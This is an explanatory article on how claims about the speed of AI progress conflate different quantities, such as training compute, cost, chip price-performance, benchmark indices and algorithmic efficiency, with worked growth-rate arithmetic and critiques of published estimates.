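# Conflated units in claims about how fast AI is progressing

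## The quantities behind claims of AI progress

People usually describe the speed of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with a growth rate, saying that something grows fivefold a year, doubles every seven months, or gets ten times cheaper. The rate may describe the computing power used to train a model, the best score on a test, the length of the tasks a model can complete, the price of its output, or the sales of the company behind it. Researchers and companies publish figures for all of these, and most are large. A rate for one of these quantities is weak evidence about the rate for another, but in forecasts and public debate, people still treat one rate as the speed of AI progress in general.

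*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, tracks several quantities that are growing at different rates. As of 5 November 2026, the computing power used to train frontier language models (the most advanced ones of their time) was growing 5× a year, the cost of training them 3.5×, and the performance per dollar of chip spending 1.49×. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, was rising by 14 points a year. Each figure measures a different quantity, so none of them is the overall speed of AI progress.

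The figures also cover different periods, so together they don't describe any single calendar year. The compute figure is an average since 2020, the chip figure is an average since 2023, and the index figure starts in September 2024. The cost figure has no stated start year.

A quantity is what someone measures, such as compute, price or a score, and a unit is what they count it in, such as operations, dollars or points. In most "unit" errors in talk about AI, people confuse one quantity with another, not one unit with another. For example, many people treat fivefold growth in arithmetic operations as fivefold growth in ability.

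### From spending to sales

The quantities form a chain. A developer spends money, much of it on chips. It runs the chips for weeks or months, and the arithmetic they perform is the training compute. The capability of the resulting model also depends on the software, meaning the algorithms and the data. Testers measure a sample of that capability. Customers use the model, and their payments become revenue. Growth in one quantity usually accompanies growth in the next, but it doesn't have to.

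Spending and computing power can grow at different rates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the largest costs of training models such as GPT-4 and Gemini were AI chips and staff, at tens of millions of dollars each. A developer that doubles its researchers' pay therefore spends more on a model without using any more computation to train it. Computing power can also grow without more spending. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, so a company with a flat chip budget would have bought nearly twice the computing power.

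Performance per dollar also depends on who is buying. In the same data, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because the Google estimate uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia estimate includes the margin that outside customers pay.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can raise it without buying more chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. There are economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and on the current trend developers will reach that length around 2027, so this source of growth may soon run out. The number of chips can also grow while training compute stays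 flat, because their owners use them to serve customers or run experiments, or haven't yet switched them on.

Figures for growth in computing power also depend on whether they cover the world's chips, one company's, or only those used for one training run. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's was growing about 4× a year.

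Chip capacity is only a rough guide even to how much work finished models can do. According to a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, raw computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, grew 4.6×. The remaining factor of about 1.8× (4.6 ÷ 2.6) must have come from something other than additional raw computing capacity.

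Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition of compute efficiency gain, which is the factor by which better software cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a developer needed 100 units of training compute last year, and better algorithms or data let it reach the same performance with 25 this year, the gain is 4×. Many people call this algorithmic progress, though much of it may come from the data.

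Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain since a stated base year. If the developer in the example also uses five times as much training compute as last year, its effective compute is 20 times last year's. This figure measures how much more compute the developer would have needed to get the same result with last year's methods, so forecasters who treat it as a measure of ability are mistaken.

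Capability can rise while training compute stays the same. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Compute can also rise without improving capability as much as it could have. A few years ago, developers changed the ratio of training data to model size, a shift known as Chinchilla rebalancing, and got higher performance from the same compute, so they had presumably been wasting some of it before.

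The catch-up rate is how fast the compute or price needed to match an already reached capability falls. It is often mistaken for the speed of the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by 9× to 900× per year, depending on the level. Developers who are catching up can use methods that leaders can't, such as distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one that already exists. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. In principle, the catch-up rate could stay high for a while even if the best models stopped improving.

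The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a statistical fit predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It measures how long the task takes a person, but is easy to misread as how long the model can keep working.

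Benchmark scores can change by more or less than capability does. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks, which raises its scores by more than its capability. Near 0% or 100% on a benchmark, models of quite different capability get about the same score, so capability can improve with little change in the score. An old model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has changed or retested the model, because the statistical fit covers all models and benchmarks together and new results affect the whole fit.

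The last link is revenue, which is price times quantity, and either can change without a change in the model. Price per token is what a provider charges for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Cost per task is the total cost of completing a task. If the price per token halves but a newer model produces four times as many tokens to complete the same task, the task costs twice as much.

Epoch AI found that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If price fell tenfold and use rose fivefold (an invented figure), revenue would halve even though the models were no worse. A big new contract raises revenue without any change in the model.

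Companies often quote run-rate, or annualized, revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. A company that sold $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion even if it sold only $5 billion in the past twelve months.

AI developers' own researchers use AI, so some of its use feeds back into the start of the chain. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a human researcher's output. An uplift of 2 may not make software improve twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

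### Growth-rate arithmetic

There are three common ways to state one rate of growth. The growth factor is the number of times a quantity multiplies in a year. The doubling time is the number of months it takes to double. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a power of ten, so a rate in OOMs per year is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor. For a doubling time of T months,

annual factor = 2^(12/T).

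A doubling time of 7 months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3× a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 10×. Going the other way, T is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the factor, so 5× a year is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOMs a year. For the dashboard as a whole, the conversions come out like this:

| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Period of the average |
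|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | since 2020 |
| Training cost | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 | not stated |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | 0.17 | since 2023 |
| Capabilities index | none (+14 points) | none | none | since September 2024 |

The same change in growth can seem larger or smaller depending on which of the three forms is used. Halving the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 makes growth sound twice as fast, and in OOMs per year it is, but the annual factor is squared, rising from 3.3 to 10.8. Percentages are also easy to misread: growth of 49% is a factor of 1.49, and a factor of 5 is growth of 400%, not 500%.

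An annual factor also assumes that the rate lasts a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, had recently been doubling roughly every month. With T = 1, the formula gives 4,096× a year, which is not a reasonable forecast. The monthly figure fairly describes a short burst, but the annual figure is an extrapolation that needs its own justification.

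The yearly growth factor between two values is the later value divided by the earlier one, raised to the power of one over the number of years between them. The same collection of analyses puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion annualized. Spending therefore grew by a factor of about 92 over the roughly 3.1 years between the midpoints of the two periods. This works out to 92^(1/3.1), or about 4.3× a year, compared with Epoch's headline figure of 4×.

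Small differences in an annual growth factor compound quickly. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, while the dashboard gives 3.5×. Over five years, the first comes to about 80× and the second to about 525×. Estimates for training compute differ less. Epoch AI gives 4.4× a year for AI models since 2010, while the 5× figure is for frontier language models since 2020. Both figures are correct, but they are averages over different years and different sets of models, so a growth rate is hard to interpret without its period and sample.

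When quantities multiply, their growth factors multiply too, and the logarithms of those factors add. Compute is roughly money spent times computing performance per dollar, so we can check the dashboard's growth figures against each other. Training cost grows 3.5× and performance per dollar 1.49×, which gives about 5.2×, close to the 5× listed for compute. In logarithms, 0.54 and 0.17 add up to about 0.72 OOMs, compared with 0.70 for compute.

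(Adding the growth factors gives 4.99, which lands even closer and is wrong. With no growth in either quantity both factors would be 1, and adding them would make compute double every year.)

The check is loose. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for yearly growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66%, so the product could be anywhere from 4.8 to 5.8 even if the cost figure is exact. The interval for compute itself is 4× to 6×. The performance figure is based on peak speeds from specification sheets and covers chips sold to all sorts of buyers, while the compute figure covers only the largest training runs. The figures also cover different periods. With the older cost figure of 2.4×, the product would be 3.6 and the check would fail. The check does at least show that the dashboard's three rates shouldn't be added up as independent signs of fast progress, because one is roughly the product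 of the other two.

Logarithms are also the right way to split growth into shares. If training time grows 1.4× a year and compute grows 5×, longer training accounts for 0.15 of the 0.70 OOMs of annual compute growth, or about a fifth. Epoch AI puts the contribution at about a third since 2018, presumably because its estimate covers different years and models.

### Scales, and what "twice as capable" would mean

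The last row of the table has no growth factor because of the kind of scale the index uses. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how their numbers can be transformed and still serve the same purpose.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. His example was the hardness of minerals. A mineral with a higher number is harder, but a step from 3 to 4 need not match a step from 8 to 9, and any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is set by convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, and "twice as much" makes sense only on this kind of scale. Length, weight and the number of eggs are all measured on ratio scales.

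Temperature is the standard illustration, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses it too. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale doesn't mark an absence of temperature. The ratio between the two readings is 2 in Celsius, 1.6 in Fahrenheit (140 and 86 degrees), and 1.1 in kelvins (333 and 303), which start from absolute zero. Differences can still be compared, since a rise from 30 °C to 60 °C is twice a rise from 30 °C to 45 °C on all three scales.

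Exam scores support fewer comparisons than temperatures do. A count of correct answers is a ratio scale, so a student who answers 80 chemistry questions correctly has twice the count of one who answers 40. But the counts support little beyond ranking how much chemistry the two students know. A student with no correct answers may still know some chemistry, and the last twenty questions may be far harder than the first twenty, or just fiddlier. Similarly, a model that goes from 20% to 40% on a benchmark has doubled its score, but we can't tell from the score whether anything else has doubled.

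Epoch AI says that absolute scores on its capabilities index are meaningless by themselves but that differences are comparable, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI is therefore claiming that the index is an interval scale, and this claim depends on the statistical model that turns benchmark results into points. Epoch AI fixed the numbers by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162.5 on that scale. Someone might report this as "8% more capable than GPT-5", but the percentage would change if Epoch AI had chosen different reference scores.

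If the scale had instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 10 and GPT-5 at 20, Fable 5 would score about 26.2, making it "31% more capable" than GPT-5. The percentage depends on the numbers chosen for those two models. On either scale, though, the step from GPT-5 to Fable 5 is about 0.62 times the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Rates of change are also differences, so they can be compared. Epoch AI gets its 14 points a year from a straight line through the 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) that set a new record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line for earlier models without that training rises 6 points a year. If the index's intervals are sound, it is legitimate to say that the frontier on the index has moved more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived. No score would justify saying that models are twice as capable,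 because that would require a ratio scale of capability, which nobody has.

Stevens added that only ratio scales properly allow logarithms. Doubling times and orders of magnitude (OOMs) are based on logarithms, so they suit compute, dollars and minutes but not the index. Epoch AI notes, however, that when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, and the time horizon would grow about 7× a year. The same models could then, without contradiction, trace a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons.

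## Training compute doubling every few months

One of the first growth rates widely quoted as the speed of AI was for training compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5× a year, and had grown more than 300,000-fold in all. OpenAI noted that Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given only a 7-fold increase over the same period.

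The post's main chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers fifteen systems. The earliest is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. The systems in between include more image models, a speech recogniser, translation systems and a bot that played the video game Dota. OpenAI picked systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate.

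OpenAI counted the operations directly where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed rate of utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is about 10^20 operations). OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold increase. Even threefold errors in opposite directions at the start and end of the period would only change the doubling time to about 2.9 or 4.1 months.

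OpenAI called compute "one input to AI progress", alongside algorithms and data, and chose to track it partly because it was easier to quantify than the other two. It thought compute per model was the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were, but it also listed important results that had needed very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 16 times AlexNet's compute and roughly one 19,000th of AlphaGo Zero's.

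### From compute to "AI performance"

Later accounts were less careful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report*, an annual survey of the field, said that before 2012 "AI results closely tracked Moore's Law" and that compute had since doubled every 3.4 months. The word "results" probably comes from an update to OpenAI's post, where it meant the systems on the chart, but a reader of the AI Index could easily take it to mean what AI had achieved.

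Some sources described the growth in training compute as growth in AI's speed or performance. Security Solutions Today's *Stanford University Finds That AI Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2019) reported that "the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) is outpacing Moore's Law", and ZME Science made a similar claim about the performance of AI algorithms. Wladawsky-Berger (2020), summarising the AI Index on his blog, applied the compute doubling time directly to performance, writing that "AI performance has been doubling every 3.4 months", for a total advance of more than 300,000×.

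That last sentence is hard to interpret. AlexNet labels photographs and AlphaGo Zero plays Go, so there is no test on which one could score 300,000 times as high as the other. The chart also includes DQN, which learned to play Atari games with about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. If compute measured performance, DQN would be a large step backwards from AlexNet.

The same swap of compute for performance appeared again with newer numbers. Discover Magazine's *AI Machines Have Beaten Moore's Law Over The Last Decade* gave a trend in training compute as the answer to how AI performance should be measured and how fast it was improving. In November 2024, Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* carried the headline claim that AI capabilities double every six months. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in a speech about scaling that "performance" used to double every 18 months and now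 doubled every six or so. A six-month doubling is 4× a year, close to estimates of growth in training compute at the time, so he may well have meant compute.

### Why Moore's law is the wrong comparison

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. OpenAI's figure measures all the arithmetic in a training run, which can double without any improvement in the chips if a developer uses twice as many or runs them for twice as long.

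OpenAI said as much in the post. Custom hardware had helped, but the growth came primarily from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Two systems in its appendix show how this worked. AlexNet trained on 2 graphics processors for about 5.5 days. About four years later, Google's Neural Architecture Search, which used AI to design neural networks, took 800 processors and 28 days. The total rose about 5,400-fold:

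400 (more chips) × 5.1 (more days) × 2.7 (faster chips) ≈ 5,400.

On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for 70% of the growth and the faster chips for only 11%. Doubling every two years would have made the chips about 4× faster over that period, so in this example chip speed fell short of Moore's law, even though the training run's compute appeared to grow much faster.

(The yardstick moved too. AI Impacts, a research group, quoted the post's original wording, which used an 18-month version of Moore's law and gave 12× for the same period instead of 7×.)

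For frontier models from 2018 on, Epoch AI split the growth in the same way:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 16 months |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 20 months |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 24 months |

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth in training compute, longer training for a third, and faster chips for about a quarter. The three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, somewhat below the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured directly, because Epoch lacks data on some of the factors for some models. Among models with data on all three, the product grows 4.27× a year.

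The row for faster chips is the closest one here to Moore's law, with a doubling time of almost exactly two years. The rest of the growth came from using more chips for longer, which gets expensive. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machines by 2025 had more than 100,000 AI chips, hardware costs in the billions of dollars, and the power draw of a medium-sized city.

### How the estimate fell to 5× a year

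*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), published within two months of OpenAI's post, argued that a trend that depends on spending can end when the money runs out. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world's total hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If the cost had grown tenfold a year along with compute, a machine that cost $5 million in 2018 would have cost $500 billion in 2023. Better chips would have delayed this only slightly.

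*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) estimated that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings.

In 2024, Epoch AI reanalyzed the history with a much larger dataset. It recommended a summary figure of 4× to 5× a year, but the individual estimates varied considerably with the models and dates included. In the table, "top ten" models were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and "notable" models met a test such as heavy citation, a record benchmark result or wide use.

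| Models | Period | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Top ten, with them | after 2018 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
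| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI treated the two AlphaGo systems as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, is also the endpoint of the 300,000-fold increase that OpenAI reported.

The 9.5× figure for language models has a different problem, which is that it includes the years when they started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems. They caught up around 2020, and growth in their training compute then slowed to about 5× a year. Someone who wanted a dramatic number could still accurately quote 9.5× as the growth in compute for notable language models.

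In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed training compute growing 5× a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, compared with 3.4 months at OpenAI's rate, a difference large enough to ruin a forecast within a few years. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from there gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. A doubling every 3.4 months gives about 2.8 × 10^26, which is 14 times that estimate. OpenAI measured only compute, so a forecast of capability based on its rate would need a further assumption about how much capability the extra compute adds.

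### When a better model used less compute

A more capable model does not necessarily take more compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gap equal to more than ten months of progress at the recent rate. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train.

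The explanation is in how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from a large body of text. Post-training then refines it. For reasoning models, this includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques reduced the pre-training compute needed for the same performance by roughly a factor of ten, though the figure depends on the benchmark. A developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

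OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because doing so would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company could spare while rivals were releasing strong models.

GPT-5 was the clearest example of a wider pattern. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3× its training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant 56×. OpenAI's o3 was one of those models, and it scores 21 points above GPT-4 on the capabilities index. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run when it came out in July 2025, but its score of 146.9 is about the same as that of o3, which came out three months earlier.

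Some people drew the opposite wrong conclusion, that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5's smaller pre-training run seemed to confirm headlines saying so. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT generations, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. It took far less, and the index still rose. Anyone measuring progress by compute in 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse.

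### What the measure leaves out

Both the estimate for GPT-5 and the general trend count only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, their estimates are 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations could differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

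Even the final run is hard to define. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one.

Reinforcement learning adds to the confusion because its compute can grow enormously before it noticeably raises a model's total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would grow 100-fold and match pre-training in eight months, while the model's total training compute would only about double. Another tenfold increase would then require a vastly larger training run, so Epoch AI doubted that the pace could last much more than a year and expected growth in total training compute to pick up again. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably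 use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

There is too little public data to say how that turned out across the industry. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run, though the list may have been out of date. If the 5× trend had continued, the largest run would by then have been above 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The best score on the capabilities index had risen about 15 points since Grok 4's release. Developers may have trained much larger models without disclosing the compute, or most of the gain may have come from better methods. Spending on compute was still growing fast at Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put OpenAI's growth in compute spending at 3× a year, but not all of the money spent on compute goes into training runs.

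When developers disclose too little about training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. Reinforcement learning uses a smaller and less certain share of a chip's peak speed than pre-training does, so the range of estimates is wide even when the number of chips and days is known. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched for ones whose benchmark scores matched those of models known to exceed that threshold. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but any correlation between compute and scores in the resulting list is partly due to how the models were selected.

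### Compute thresholds in law

Compute is still a useful proxy for AI capabilities over long periods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade, with better algorithms contributing much of the rest, and called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". Developers can also estimate how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test.

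Legislators use training compute to set regulatory thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. Both laws count later training, such as fine-tuning, as well as the initial run. Compute can be a rougher measure here than in a claim about the speed of AI progress, because a threshold only has to pick out models that deserve closer attention, and the EU can also designate a model that falls below its threshold.

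California's 10^26 FLOP threshold does not reliably separate more capable models from less capable ones when their training compute is close to it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month. According to a note reproduced in Willison (2025), Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It was probably still more capable than Grok 3, since it scores 141.8 on the capabilities index and Grok 3 scores 139.1, though their error ranges overlap slightly.

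A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. If training compute grows 5× a year, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, when many of them would be well behind the frontier.

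## Three estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year

Developers keep improving their software, so the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Three well-known estimates put the gain at around threefold a year. Epoch AI researchers found that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was "maybe ~4x/year", which means halving every six months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated around 3× a year, or halving every 7.6 months.

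Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2026 that these three estimates don't independently confirm one another. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he pointed out that the first two are about training a model, while the third is about running one. He also thinks the two training figures are misleading, for different reasons. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and most of his case rests on other people's experiments.

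### What each of the three counts

Epoch AI's figure counts arithmetic operations. Amodei's may count money. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei describes innovations as "compute multipliers", and says that a 2× multiplier gets a 40% score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He starts from a 2020 estimate by his team of 1.68× a year, notes that it left out efficiency and hardware, and then guesses 4× for today. If his 4× includes cheaper hardware, and hardware improves at the 1.49× a year on Epoch AI's dashboard, only about 2.7× is left for software. (Byrnes suspects a further problem, that some of the 4× is hardware tuning that people also count as growth in compute.)

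The 2020 estimate was also for a different kind of AI, image classifiers. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

*The Price of Progress* started with the price of reaching a given benchmark score. To estimate efficiency from price, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open models, which reduces the effect of competition between sellers, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining 3× is the yearly gain in the efficiency of running models.

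The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can change independently. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of training tokens. The compute needed to run a model depends mostly on N. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and a year later another trains one with 5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Both training runs take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the models score the same, running efficiency has doubled and training efficiency hasn't changed.

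Developers make this kind of trade on purpose. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100× relative to the data-to-parameter ratio that makes the best use of training compute, because the resulting models are cheaper to run. Reasoning models often involve the opposite trade, since they can reach a given score with less training compute but write many more tokens per answer.

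Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the 3× for running models. A commenter objected that distillation should help only once, because if large models and their small copies improve in step, the gap between them stays the same. Byrnes replied that the estimate holds the score fixed, not the gap. For example, one developer might distill a large model into a copy with 100 billion parameters, and another might later distill a better large model into a copy with 40 billion that scores just as well. Running a model with that score would then cost less than half as much, even though the distillation method is the same. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the 3× it explains.

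### How Epoch AI got eight months

The halving time comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models published from 2012 to 2023, all tested on one of three standard bodies of text. Their measure of performance was the loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token. They began with an existing scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of data:

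L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, E is the part of it that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow with the year of publication, Y:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

In this equation, a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. The constants a and b set how fast that bonus grows from the reference year Y₀. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add, and the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, follows from the doubling times for effective parameters and effective data:

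1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

As a made-up example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation and preferred one that gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is 2.7× a year, with a range from 1.8× to 6.3×. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation on updated data gave a wider range, from 1.5× to 64×.

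The equation assumes that software quality depends only on the date. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since called this "clearly false", because some developers have better algorithms and data than others. A commenter on Byrnes's post gave the example of DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, which matched the scores of two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test called HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of their compute. Byrnes thinks the reason may be that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that differences between developers could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

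Ho and colleagues also extrapolated their rate to a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. They warned that nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000×, and that some innovations might help large models much more than small ones.

### Catching up at 60× a year

A simpler method needs no scaling law. An analyst picks a score and lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line drawn through these models on a logarithmic chart gives the catch-up rate.

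Each line usually has only a few models on it, which can make the estimate unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and by Epoch AI's estimate used around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models gives an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, per year.

An analysis from December 2025 used this method on models released between March 2023 and September 2025, and its headline result was 60× a year. Its author took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and used a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The slopes ranged from about 2× a year to about 30,000×, with a median of 16×. The author averaged their logarithms, using weights chosen by judgment, and rounded the result of 1.76 OOMs a year, or 57×, up to 60×.

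Much of the gap between those two results comes from one line, which shows the compute required to score 45 on the index falling by a factor of 30,000 a year. Without that line, the same weights give about 25×.

Critics objected that the method can start a line with a model like xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute for its ability, making almost any later model look like a breakthrough. The author repeated the calculation without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and got 44×, with the median unchanged at 16×. Other objections are harder to test. Newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks, and many of the most efficient models are missing because their developers don't disclose compute.

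The comparison also leaves out the cost of running a model. As a check, the author compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released 7.5 months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training efficiency improved roughly 40× a year. But it cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and it generated far more tokens per answer.

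The author's overall guess was more modest than the headline. Epoch AI reports it as 20× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×. One of the sharpest critics agreed that 3× was too low for catching up, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

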